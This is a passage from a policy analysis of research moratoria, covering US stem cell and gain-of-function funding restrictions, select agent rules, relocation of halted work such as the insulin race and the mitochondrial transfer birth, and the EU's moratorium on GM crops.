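The study provides much less evidence about the technology's pace worldwide. After controlling for differences between individual papers, citations to the stem cell papers did not grow significantly faster or slower than citations to the RNA interference papers after 2001. This gives no sign that the policy slowed the field globally, but it does not rule out a modest loss or gain.

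### Who recovered, and how

The 25 leading American research universities lost less output than other American institutions, about 33 per cent on average compared with 46 per cent. Their output fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely. The other institutions began to fall behind in 2001 and had not caught up by 2007.

Private money probably explains much of this difference. Harvard University set up a stem cell institute in 2004, which had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Several of its scientists kept separate laboratories for work that federal money could not support. A less famous university would have struggled to raise that much. Even Harvard needed time to find donors and build laboratories, which fits the delay of two or three years before the recovery. State grants came too late to start the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to award any,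 did so in December 2005.

Working with foreign partners also limited the decline. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but showed no effect afterwards, while papers with only American authors fell much further. An American with a collaborator in Israel or Britain could leave the experiments ineligible for public money to the collaborator's laboratory and do the rest at home.

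The restriction held back the scientists who depended most on federal money and had the fewest alternatives. Furman and colleagues were surprised by how well American research withstood it, and they suggest that the total amount of funding may matter more than conditions like these. But the field was unusually well placed to recover. It was small, so the missing grants were cheap to replace, and patients' hopes for cures appealed to donors. A restriction on an expensive field without that appeal might have longer-lasting effects.

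### What citations can and cannot show

Citations are a good way to track this research because early work on human embryonic stem cells depended on the methods and materials of a few laboratories, so almost any later paper in the field would cite at least one of them. A count of papers that mention stem cells would include a good deal of research unrelated to the 1998 breakthrough.

Citation counts miss research that didn't build on the cited papers. If Americans had abandoned the established methods and invented new ones, the study would have recorded a loss even if science had benefited. Citation counts also give every citing paper equal weight, whether it created a new cell line or only mentioned Thomson's discovery in its introduction. Furman and colleagues suggest that Americans may have kept doing the research but stopped citing the controversial papers to avoid attracting their funders'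 attention. That seems unlikely to explain much of the drop, because work on the older lines was eligible for federal money and researchers using them had little reason to avoid those citations.

A more serious limitation is that the count combines research on eligible lines, which the policy funded, with research on newer lines, which it restricted. The shortfall therefore measures follow-on research as a whole, and research on newer lines in federally funded laboratories may have fallen much further. Citations also do not measure progress toward a treatment.

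### Companies after 2001

Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, followed cell therapies, which are treatments made from living cells, as companies moved them into clinical or preclinical trials. They concluded that the funding restriction led American companies to start fewer projects and made the projects they did start more likely to fail. They counted a project as failed if the company stopped developing it and found nobody to license it.

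Annual counts of new projects give them only weak support, because numbers this small fluctuate and the policy was already in force in 2002. American companies began 26 projects that year and foreign companies 5. By 2005 the figures were 10 and 24, but in 2006 American companies were ahead again. Longer periods are more informative.

| Projects begun | US companies | Foreign companies | US share | US projects that failed | Foreign projects that failed |
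|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 41 | 19 | 68% | 76% | 79% |
| 2001–2003 | 52 | 27 | 66% | 92% | 85% |
| 2004–2008 | 106 | 107 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 2009–2011 | 52 | 79 | 40% | 27% | 24% |

Before the policy, American companies started about 10 projects a year, and in the three years after it they started 17 a year. Their share of the world total barely changed at first, then fell as foreign companies expanded, and kept falling after Obama lifted the restriction. Some of that decline could be a delayed effect of the policy, since a therapy takes years to reach a trial, but the pattern would look the same if other countries were generally catching up.

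The failure rates fit the policy's timing better. American projects begun in 2001–2003 failed more often than foreign ones, and the difference had reversed by the next period. But the 2001–2003 gap amounts to about four projects, since about 48 of the 52 American projects failed and 44 would have failed at the foreign rate. The gap was clearly statistically significant only in the analysis with the most controls. The low rates for 2009–2011 mainly reflect how little time those projects had had to fail.

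Huang and Jong also report that American universities' share of cell therapy deals fell from 15.8 per cent in 1998–2000 to 10.3 per cent in 2001–2003. But the total number of deals rose from 63 to 107, so the universities made about 10 deals before the policy and 11 after it. Their share had been 34 per cent up to 1997, so most of the decline came before Bush took office.

More than two-fifths of the projects used the patient's own cells, which the policy did not restrict. Huang and Jong think the damage spread because investors and managers lost confidence in the whole area once government support for part of it weakened. That is plausible, and a brief loss of confidence in 2001–2003 would match the dip in citations. But their figures are too small to establish it, and they do not show that the policy delayed any particular treatment.

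### Three years without money for some virus research

The next American funding restriction followed a series of laboratory accidents. In 2014 government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, but as Epstein recounts, they drew attention to what an accident with an enhanced virus might do. Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group called for curtailing the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been properly assessed. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely.

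That October the White House largely sided with the first group and paused funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. HHS's *Deliberative Process and Funding Pause on Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research* explains that the pause applied to every federal agency, so scientists could not move a project from one agency to another. The head of an agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

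When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said that it had at first stopped 21 projects and that the agency had later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Nearly half of the projects had resumed before then. If the other eleven had stopped completely for the full 38 months, the loss would be about 35 project-years, plus the time the exempted projects lost while waiting.

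No study like that of Furman and colleagues appears to exist for this pause. One would be difficult to do because eleven projects are too few to noticeably change the output of virology, a field that produces thousands of papers a year. But three years was a long time for the few laboratories that specialised in these experiments. The pause probably slowed their small line of research considerably and the wider field hardly at all.

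Most of the delay came from deliberation. The government's advisers delivered their recommendations in May 2016, after two public symposia and a commissioned study of risks and benefits. The White House took another eight months to turn the recommendations into guidance, and the health department took eleven more to adopt a review system. Other departments never adopted one, so the pause continued for them.

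Under the new system, the health department reviewed proposals for research likely to create a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen by enhancing an existing one. Reviewers outside the funding agency applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Surveillance and vaccine production were exempt.

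Only four proposals went through this review in about seven years. Two came from projects that the pause had frozen, and the department approved both in modified form. It funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. So at most two of the eleven projects that had never received exemptions returned through the review. The scientists behind the others may have redesigned them, dropped them or found that the new definition did not cover them.

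The small number surprised people who had helped to write the policy. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the review missed most of the work. The pause had a similar weakness, because funding agencies had to judge in advance what an experiment might produce. The NIH decided that the pause did not cover a coronavirus project it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but it required the researchers there to stop and report back if their results crossed a set threshold. Critics have disputed that decision ever since. A funding restriction covers only the work that the funder recognises as restricted, so the share covered in the formula for relative pace is lower even when no one breaks a rule.

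### The 2025 order

On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order for a broader halt. It suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and gave officials 120 days to write a lasting policy (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). In June the NIH (2025) announced that it would immediately begin terminating or suspending projects.

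The policy was due in early September, but Reason (2025) reported that the White House missed the deadline. The document appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late, and the suspension continued in the meantime. As in 2014, a halt meant to last until a new policy was ready lasted much longer than planned.

*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese article on the new rules, reports that the 2025 suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that the projects were still suspended in September 2026. That is nearly twice the number stopped in 2014, and the research is of a different kind. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

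The July 2026 policy turns part of the temporary suspension into a lasting funding ban. The United States Government (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, or recreating one that is extinct. It will not fund research that aims at such an outcome, or runs a substantial risk of it, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only might lead to such an outcome can receive funding after an independent board reviews it, which should take no more than 90 days. The policy covers toxins and any microorganism, not just the three kinds of virus named in the earlier pause.

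In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. By this report's definitions it is still a funding restriction, but it reaches further into private research than the stem cell policy did. An institution that accepts federal money for life sciences must look for restricted research that others are paying for and report it to the government every year. Violators can lose their federal grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. A university may well decide that no private grant is worth that risk, so a separate laboratory like the one that allowed stem cell research to continue at Harvard would be less attractive here.

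Supporters of the policy consider some experiments too dangerous to fund, regardless of their benefits. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the restricted categories are broad enough to weaken the country's response to infectious disease, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. One of the society's officers would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects the policy to discourage all research into infectious disease.

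Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. This vagueness could slow research, because scientists must judge their own proposals before they apply and could lose their funding if they make a mistake. A cautious researcher might avoid an experiment that the board would have approved. The count of 40 halted projects would not include that experiment, so it may understate the policy's effect.

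The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to create the review board and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. Publication data cannot yet show how the order has affected research output.

### Making research dearer instead of stopping it

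Governments can also make research more expensive while leaving it legal and fully funded, as the United States did with its rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the rules to 1995, when a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post. No law forbade him to have the bacteria, and prosecutors could convict him only of wire fraud. From 1997, laboratories that shipped or received listed agents had to register with the government.

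The rules became much stricter after someone sent anthrax through the post in 2001, killing five people. Congress barred several categories of people, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction, from possessing the agents. From 2002 it required laboratories to register even if they only stored an agent, and the government began vetting everyone with access. By the end of 2012 the scheme covered more than 400 facilities and over 13,000 people. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* reports that the Department of Defense and other agencies imposed additional, stricter requirements.

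In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*, Dias and colleagues (2010) tested whether these laws had harmed research. They compared work on anthrax and Ebola, which are both on the list, with work on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on it. Their most striking result concerned the number of papers per million dollars of American research funding.

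| Subject | Papers per $1 million before the 2002 law | After | Fall | After ÷ before, relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% | 0.27 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% | 0.66 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 35% | 1 |

The last column corrects for the fall in *Klebsiella* research, which was not regulated. If anthrax and Ebola research would otherwise have followed the same trend, anthrax research produced about a quarter as many papers per dollar as expected, and Ebola research about two-thirds as many.

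Yet the total number of papers on both regulated subjects rose. After the anthrax letters, the government increased spending on defence against biological attack by more than enough to make up for the fall in papers per dollar. A laboratory can offset higher costs with a larger federal grant, but it cannot use one to escape a funding pause. Both measures are needed to judge the rules, because total output alone would suggest that they did no harm, and papers per dollar alone would suggest that the field had collapsed.

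The surge in funding is also the main reason not to attribute the whole fall to the rules. If the same amount of money produced 3 papers instead of 17 while the total number of papers rose, spending on anthrax must have grown more than fivefold. Few fields could absorb that much money so quickly without producing less per dollar, because the best projects usually get funded first and newcomers need time to learn the subject. Much of the new money may also have gone into secure buildings, vaccines and drugs, which yield few papers for their cost. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable boom, so comparing anthrax with it cannot remove these effects.

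The delay between funding and publication can also exaggerate the fall. Suppose spending doubles every year and each paper appears two years after its grant. Dividing this year's papers by this year's spending would then make research look a quarter as productive as it was, even if each dollar still produced as many papers as before.

Anthrax and Ebola came under the same laws, but papers per dollar fell much further for anthrax. The rules may have burdened anthrax laboratories more, since scientists already studied Ebola under the highest containment and were used to heavy security. But anthrax was also the agent used in the attacks, which made it an obvious target for the new money. The rules and the money were both responses to the attacks and came at the same time, so comparing papers per dollar before and after 2002 cannot separate their effects.

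## Relocation: when halted work moves to another place or funder

Halted work can move to another country, to a state or city with looser rules, or to a private funder. Scientists can also stay where they are and leave only the restricted step to a collaborator abroad.

Federal rules denied money to American research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) unless a national ethics board had reviewed the project, and in 1980 the government let the board lapse. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes how the research continued at private centres, which paid for it with patients' fees and donations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices. It is harder to say for IVF than for stem cell research whether private money made up for the missing federal money, because nobody knows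 how much IVF research the government would have funded.

### Where the stem cell papers came from

Vakili and colleagues took the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published by the end of 2010 and recorded the countries where the authors worked. They did the same for papers on other stem cells and on RNA interference. Then they sorted the countries by policy. Ten, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, had laws or cultural norms that constrained research on embryonic cells, while 34 had flexible policies. The United States got its own category because the research was legal there but federal money for it was limited.

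| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share of papers was at least as high in embryonic stem cell research as in the two comparison fields, and Vakili and colleagues conclude that the 2001 policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. The constrained countries' share was less than half of what would be expected from the comparison fields. Germany and Japan each produced 4 per cent of the embryonic stem cell papers but 7 to 10 per cent of the papers in the other two fields.

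The most likely reason for this contrast is that American scientists only had to replace their funding. The constrained countries typically made the research itself illegal, so private funding didn't help. Scientists there had to emigrate, find a foreign partner or study something else.

It is less clear whether the research that the constrained countries did not do moved abroad or was never done. Suppose, based on other stem cell research, that an unconstrained world would have published 100 papers on embryonic stem cells: 28 from the constrained countries, 29 from the United States and 43 from the flexible countries. If 17 of the 28 papers moved abroad, 5 to the United States and 12 to flexible countries, the constrained, American and flexible shares would be 11, 34 and 55 per cent. If instead nobody wrote 19 of the 28, the remaining 81 papers would split into 11, 36 and 53 per cent. Both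 results are close to the real figures, so publication shares cannot show whether the constraints barely reduced the field's output or cut it by nearly a fifth.

The same arithmetic weakens the case that the American policy had no overall effect. When Germany and Japan fall behind, the American share should rise even if American scientists change nothing, yet the American share of embryonic stem cell papers was higher than in only one of the two comparison fields. Comparing the United States with the flexible countries alone is more informative. For every 100 papers those countries published in each field, Americans published about 63 on embryonic stem cells, 67 on other stem cells and 92 on RNA interference. By this measure, American output on embryonic stem cells was 7 per cent lower than expected from the comparison with other stem cells and 31 per cent lower than expected from the comparison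 with RNA interference. Some of that gap may exist because flexible countries saw an opening and invested more, which would lower the American ratio without reducing American research.

### How an early shortfall disappears from the total

In *Public Funding Impacts Progress of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2008), Aaron Levine, a policy researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compared each country's share of embryonic stem cell papers with its share in less contentious fields. The United States published 36 per cent of the stem cell papers, more than any other country, but this was 10 percentage points below its share in the other fields. Britain was 5.3 points above its usual share, Israel 4.6, China 3.2 and Singapore 2.6. Australia, which allowed new lines from fertility-treatment embryos but for several years banned the use of cells from cloned embryos, was only 1.6 points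 above.

Critics quoted in Gawrylewski's *Policies stymie stem cell progress* objected that a count of papers leaves out patents and the rules on clinical trials. One added that scientists in countries that appeared to underperform might be aiming for more prestigious journals. Levine pointed out that scientists at companies have less reason to publish, which is a problem for any study of relocation. An American project that moved from a university to a company could disappear from his figures even though the work continued.

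Much of the disagreement between Levine and Vakili's team arises because they studied different periods. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) tracks the American share of each field over time. In 2002–2005 it was 30 per cent for embryonic stem cells and 39 per cent for RNA interference, a gap close to Levine's 10 points. In 2006–2008 the figures were 31 and 34 per cent. The comparison by Vakili and colleagues, which runs to 2010, shows no gap. The gap narrowed mostly because the American share of RNA interference research fell as other countries took it up.

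The field also grew so quickly that the early years barely affect the total. Suppose the policy had kept American scientists from publishing 15 papers by the end of 2003. That would have been a severe loss, since the whole world had published only 42 by then. But 15 papers is about 2 per cent of the roughly 630 that Americans had published by 2010, too few to notice in a share for the whole period. The yearly estimates by Furman and colleagues can therefore show a steep fall and a recovery that don't appear in the total.

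The studies also define the field differently. Furman's team counted papers citing the 1998 discovery. Moon and Cho mention an earlier suggestion that American performance declines by that measure but holds up if one counts papers that create or use the cells.

The early loss may still matter even if researchers eventually publish as many papers as they would have otherwise. Later experiments build on earlier ones, so a method that arrives two years late can delay the treatments that depend on it.

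### Leaving the restricted step to a partner

The American policy most affected derivation, the creation of new cell lines. Moon and Cho therefore sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by subject, and found that only 94 were about derivation. Far more were about differentiation, in which stem cells turn into other kinds of cell. A smaller group dealt with medical uses.

The United States' share of derivation research fell from 25 per cent in 1998–2001 to 14 per cent in 2002–2005, while its share of differentiation research rose from 25 to 32 per cent. China and Israel concentrated on derivation during those years. In 2006–2008 the American share of derivation research rose to 27 per cent, and the shares of China, South Korea and Britain fell.

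These percentages come from very few papers. American scientists published five on derivation in 2002–2005, compared with about eleven expected from their overall share of the field. That shortfall is small, but it may have mattered more than its size suggests, because one new cell line can supply many laboratories. Moon and Cho doubt that Americans stopped simply because they already had enough lines, since scientists were actively using only four of those the government had approved.

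Four of the five papers had foreign co-authors. Over the whole period, 70 per cent of American derivation papers had them, compared with 37 per cent for differentiation and 23 per cent for RNA interference. This is consistent with Americans leaving the restricted step to partners abroad. But the habit may have begun before Bush's policy. Both American derivation papers from 1998–2001 also had foreign co-authors, although federal money did not support that research then either. Nor can we tell from a list of authors which laboratory created the cells.

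Vakili and colleagues offer further, though weak, evidence of strategic collaboration. They suggest that foreign partnerships may have been a hedge against restrictions at home. From 2002 to 2010, American embryonic stem cell researchers worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones. In the comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5. But flexible countries also published about 4.9 times as many embryonic stem cell papers as constrained countries, and about 1.5 times as many papers in the comparison fields. Americans choosing partners at random from the researchers publishing in each field would have produced much the same pattern.

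By 2006–2008, American scientists needed less foreign help. Ten of the 30 derivation papers they published in those years had no foreign co-author, compared with one in the previous four years. Moon and Cho credit new funding and friendlier state governments.

### Money from the states

American states provided $250 million for human embryonic stem cell research in 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues. That was several times what the federal government had spent on it two years earlier. California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey began funding it in 2005 or 2006, and Maryland and New York followed in 2007 or 2008.

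Until about 2007, the number of papers followed a similar trend in states with and without such programmes. It then rose sharply in the states that had started early and fell in those that never funded the research. Maryland and New York fell behind at first and recovered once their funding arrived. California eventually produced 30 per cent of the papers and Massachusetts 12 per cent.

Some of these states already had strong universities and companies, which probably made their voters and politicians more willing to pay. But those strengths alone would not explain why the trends separated only after the funding began. The decline in the other states suggests that part of the growth came from scientists or projects moving between states. If so, a count of new papers in California overstates how much the state programmes added to American research.

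Levine noted that scientists under the new arrangement had to follow different rules from each state and foundation, and he thought most would have preferred clear oversight from a supportive federal government.

### A moratorium in one city

A city can also halt research, but its scientists need to move only a short distance to continue their work. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA experiments at P3, the second-highest containment level. Some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned at a public hearing of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory" (Cambridge Day, 2026).

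On 7 July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by activists who wanted a much broader halt, criticized the moratorium for covering only experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. Other recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) continued. The council later extended the moratorium by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

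Meanwhile a board of residents, none of them research scientists, studied the risks. Its members included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously decided that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. In February 1977 the council turned almost all of their recommendations into law. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* records that Vellucci's attempt to ban the research failed the same night. The Cambridge City Council's ordinance added requirements including a written safety manual and compulsory training for everyone in the laboratory.

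The moratorium probably delayed Harvard very little, because the university had not yet built the disputed laboratory. Gil (1978), in *A Scientific Race*, reports that researchers began work there on Halloween 1978, some 20 months after the moratorium ended. For the previous year, Walter Gilbert's Harvard team had been using a P3 laboratory at MIT, also in Cambridge, because it was waiting for a suitable building.

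### The insulin race

Gilbert's team was trying to make bacteria produce insulin, which people with diabetes got from cattle and pigs at the time. Its two main rivals were a UCSF group led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman, and Boyer's company, Genentech, which worked with chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles.

Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, explains how the federal guidelines affected the contest. Both university teams used natural genes, which they copied from the genetic messages in pancreatic cells. They could work with rat genes in a P3 laboratory, but natural human genes required P4 containment. In practice, that meant using a military laboratory for biological warfare research, and hardly anyone could get access to one.

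So in 1978 both teams went abroad. Axel Ullrich of UCSF took his materials to a French facility owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, where the containment rules were slightly looser. Gilbert and three colleagues got a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre, and Biogen, a new biotechnology company, paid for the trip. Both attempts failed because the materials were contaminated, Ullrich's on the journey and Gilbert's during the preparations for travel. Gilbert's team discovered this only after a good deal of work, when too little of the month remained to start again.

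Genentech stayed in California. Its collaborators built an artificial gene for human insulin from chemicals that anyone could buy. The guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech could work with minimal precautions in a rented warehouse. On 24 August 1978 its team got bacteria to produce human insulin. Lilly signed an agreement with the company soon afterwards and was selling the drug by 1983.

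Changing the method had the same effect as relocation, though it falls outside this report's definition, because the work continued outside the rules. It was also much more successful than moving abroad. But the exemption may not have decided the race. Stern gives most of the credit to Genentech's focus on a single commercial goal, while university laboratories also had to train students and answer broader scientific questions. He thinks Ullrich would have finished behind Genentech even if the experiments in France had gone well, and that Gilbert might have roughly tied.

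The rules may therefore have affected who won, and by what method, more than the date. They also favoured a method that taught biologists less, because an artificial gene can make insulin but reveals little about how the natural gene works. Gilbert told Gil that the approach suited only small genes.

### Did clear rules bring companies to Cambridge?

Biogen opened its first American facility in 1983 near MIT, in the Kendall Square area of Cambridge. Many companies followed, and 130 now hold city permits for biological research. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, told Cambridge Day that the city's experience and oversight were part of its appeal.

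A company that plans to spend millions on a laboratory has good reason to fear a sudden ban, so a city that has already had its dispute and written its rules is a safer choice than one that has not. Cambridge also kept its rules up to date. McKibben (1980) reports in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* that the council revived its dormant panel to consider commercial production. Companies still came, even though they ended up with stricter rules than universities had faced.

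But the companies had other reasons to come. Harvard and MIT supplied scientists, ideas and founders. Gilbert chaired Biogen's scientific board and later left Harvard to become the company's president, so Biogen had reason to settle nearby. Lipson also helps to run the system he praises. Eight other cities and two states passed laws on DNA research after Cambridge did. If clear rules attract companies, these places should have gained more biotechnology firms than similar places without such laws. Until someone makes that comparison, the Cambridge story is only weak evidence that strict, predictable rules attract an industry, though it is good evidence that they need not drive one away.

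### A birth between New York and Mexico

In September 2016 news broke that a baby boy had been born through a procedure that had never succeeded before. Science News' *First 'three-parent baby' born from nuclear transfer* reported that his mother carried a mutation that causes Leigh syndrome, which had killed her two earlier children. The mutation was in her mitochondria, small structures that supply cells with energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. John Zhang of the New Hope Fertility Center in New York moved the chromosomes from one of her eggs into a donor's egg that had healthy mitochondria and no chromosomes, then fertilised it with her husband's sperm.

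Most of the procedure took place in the United States, although the first reports placed it in Mexico and a team member said they had gone there because there were "no rules". According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, the team altered the egg in New York and shipped the embryo to its branch in Guadalajara. Doctors there transferred it to the patient, who came from Jordan, and she returned to New York to give birth.

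The remark about Mexican law was also wrong. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, found that federal law prohibits some uses of the technique and state law prohibits others. They wrote this mistakenly believing that the whole procedure had happened in Mexico, and later published a correction. The team was looking for a place without rules, but Mexico may have had rules that nobody was enforcing.

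In the United States, a doctor needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before trying the technique on patients, because the agency regulates an embryo altered in this way as a drug. Since December 2015, Congress has blocked that authorisation with a rider, a condition attached to a spending bill. The rider forbids the FDA to use any money to accept an application for a trial in which someone intentionally creates or modifies an embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. Although it formally limits only the agency's spending, the rider works as a legal ban because it covers privately funded trials and no trial can lawfully begin without the FDA's authorisation.

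The rider cannot be the reason Zhang's team went to Mexico. The boy was born in April 2016, so the embryo transfer must have taken place in the summer of 2015, before Congress passed the rider. But when Zhang asked the FDA later in April 2016 for a meeting about a clinical trial, the rider required the agency to refuse.

Congress has had to renew the rider in each year's spending bill. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) describes how it nearly lapsed. Sanford Bishop, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, left it out of the fiscal 2020 bill but then agreed to restore it as a safeguard until other committees took up the subject. Nita Lowey also accepted this, although she objected that the rider denied every application regardless of merit. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House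 included the rider again in the bill it passed in June 2026.

### What keeps work from moving

Zhang's team moved only the simplest part of its work, the embryo transfer, which is routine at any fertility clinic. The delicate manipulation of the eggs stayed in New York, where the clinic already had the trained people and special equipment. The insulin teams had to move the difficult part, and a month in a borrowed laboratory left them no time to correct a mistake. Permanent relocation avoids that problem, but it means persuading people to leave their colleagues, students and homes.

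Medical research needs patients as well. A few families will travel a long way for a treatment they can't get at home, but scientists learn little from one family. Zhang's team reported that the boy was healthy at seven months. Little news has followed, and his parents have declined further tests of his mitochondrial DNA unless the tests would benefit his health. A proper trial would have enrolled more families and followed all of them for years. Work that relocates like this may continue but advance the technology much less than it would have at home.

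A scientist who goes abroad can also face punishment on returning. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and the other in Italy. Cook-Deegan explains that American rules on human research still applied because they covered everyone at an institution that had signed an agreement with the government, wherever the experiment took place and whoever paid for it. Cline had to resign as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the report of the investigation to any proposal for similar research. Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to Cline's reputation was the heaviest penalty, and that most molecular biologists still recognised Cline's name more than 15 years later.

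That kind of punishment works best on people who need grants and the respect of other scientists. Zhang ran a private clinic with paying patients, so the government had to rely on other powers. In August 2017 the FDA (2017) wrote to him that he had exported the embryo unlawfully, and objected that he was still advertising the technique after promising not to use it again in the United States without permission.

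Not everyone agreed that Zhang had broken the law. Norbert Gleicher and colleagues accused the team in a medical journal of a "clearly established intent to breach FDA guidelines", and *Response first birth following spindle cell transfer* (2017) replied that Gleicher's group was misinformed. In its letter, the FDA imposed no penalty but asked Zhang to explain in writing how he would correct the violation and prevent another.

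## Bans on sale and use: genetically modified crops and human cloning

A government can slow a technology by banning the sale of the resulting products, even if all the research stays legal. Companies pay for research because they expect to earn the money back, so a sales ban can lead them to stop.

In an invented example, a company must spend €60 million to develop a crop that would earn €200 million in Europe if approved. With a 50 per cent chance of approval, its expected earnings are €100 million and the project is worth starting. If a moratorium lowers that chance to 10 per cent, expected earnings fall to €20 million and the project is no longer worth starting. A delay alone does less harm. If the company were sure that the moratorium would only postpone its sales by five years, and it discounted future money at 10 per cent a year, the €200 million would be worth about €124 million today.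 With a 50 per cent chance of approval, expected earnings would then be about €62 million, just enough to cover the cost.

The effect of a sales ban on research also depends on the company's other markets. If the same crop would sell in Iowa, the company can drop its European trials and continue in America. For a sales ban, s (the share of work covered) in the formula for relative pace has to include research that depended on sales in the closed market, even though that research is legal.

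### Europe stops approving crops

The European Union approved its last genetically modified (GM) crop of the 1990s in October 1998. The following June, environment ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend approvals until the EU had stricter rules, including rules for labelling and tracing GM products. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) calls this a de facto moratorium, because no law declared it. It ended on 19 May 2004, when the European Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn for food use (Scott, *Euro GM moratorium ends*).

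By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panel reported in September 2006. According to the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006), the main finding was that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel began its work. The panel held that this had caused "undue delay" in approvals, but CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* points out that the panel did not consider whether GM products were safe. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* stresses that the ruling left room for moratoria in some circumstances.

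The ruling came too late to end the moratorium and did little to reopen the market. The panel imposed no sanctions, and *Contested frames* (Lieberman and Zito) reports that GM foods were still hard to find in European shops four years later. By then, shoppers and supermarkets were probably doing more than the law to keep GM foods out.

### Field trials after 1998

The moratorium covered only sales, so companies and universities could still test GM plants outdoors if they notified a national authority first. Yet notifications fell 76 per cent, from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001, and then to an estimated 33 in 2002, according to a *Nature Biotechnology* article that GMWatch reposted as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*. The United States was receiving 900 to 1,100 notifications a year.

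A European notification could cover several years of trials, while the American system required a new one every year, so the trends are more informative than the totals, which are not comparable. Lheureux and Menrad found no similar decline in the United States, where the number of authorised trials was rising. If European notifications would otherwise have stayed at their 1998 level, their relative pace in 2001 was about 0.24.

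In a survey for the European Commission, 61 per cent of companies said they had cancelled GM projects, compared with 39 per cent of universities and research institutes, the NZ Herald reported. One would expect this difference if the loss of future sales were causing the cancellations, since universities depend less on sales. But companies also cancel projects in markets without a moratorium, and without a matching American survey the figures are not enough to determine how many cancellations the moratorium caused.

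Plants that produce medicines featured in 11 per cent of European laboratory projects on GM plants, but in only 16 European field trial notifications from 1991 to 2001, less than 1 per cent of the total. American officials allowed 315 such trials between January 1991 and June 2002, most of them after 1998. European scientists were apparently still studying these plants in the laboratory but stopping before the expensive stage that leads to a product.

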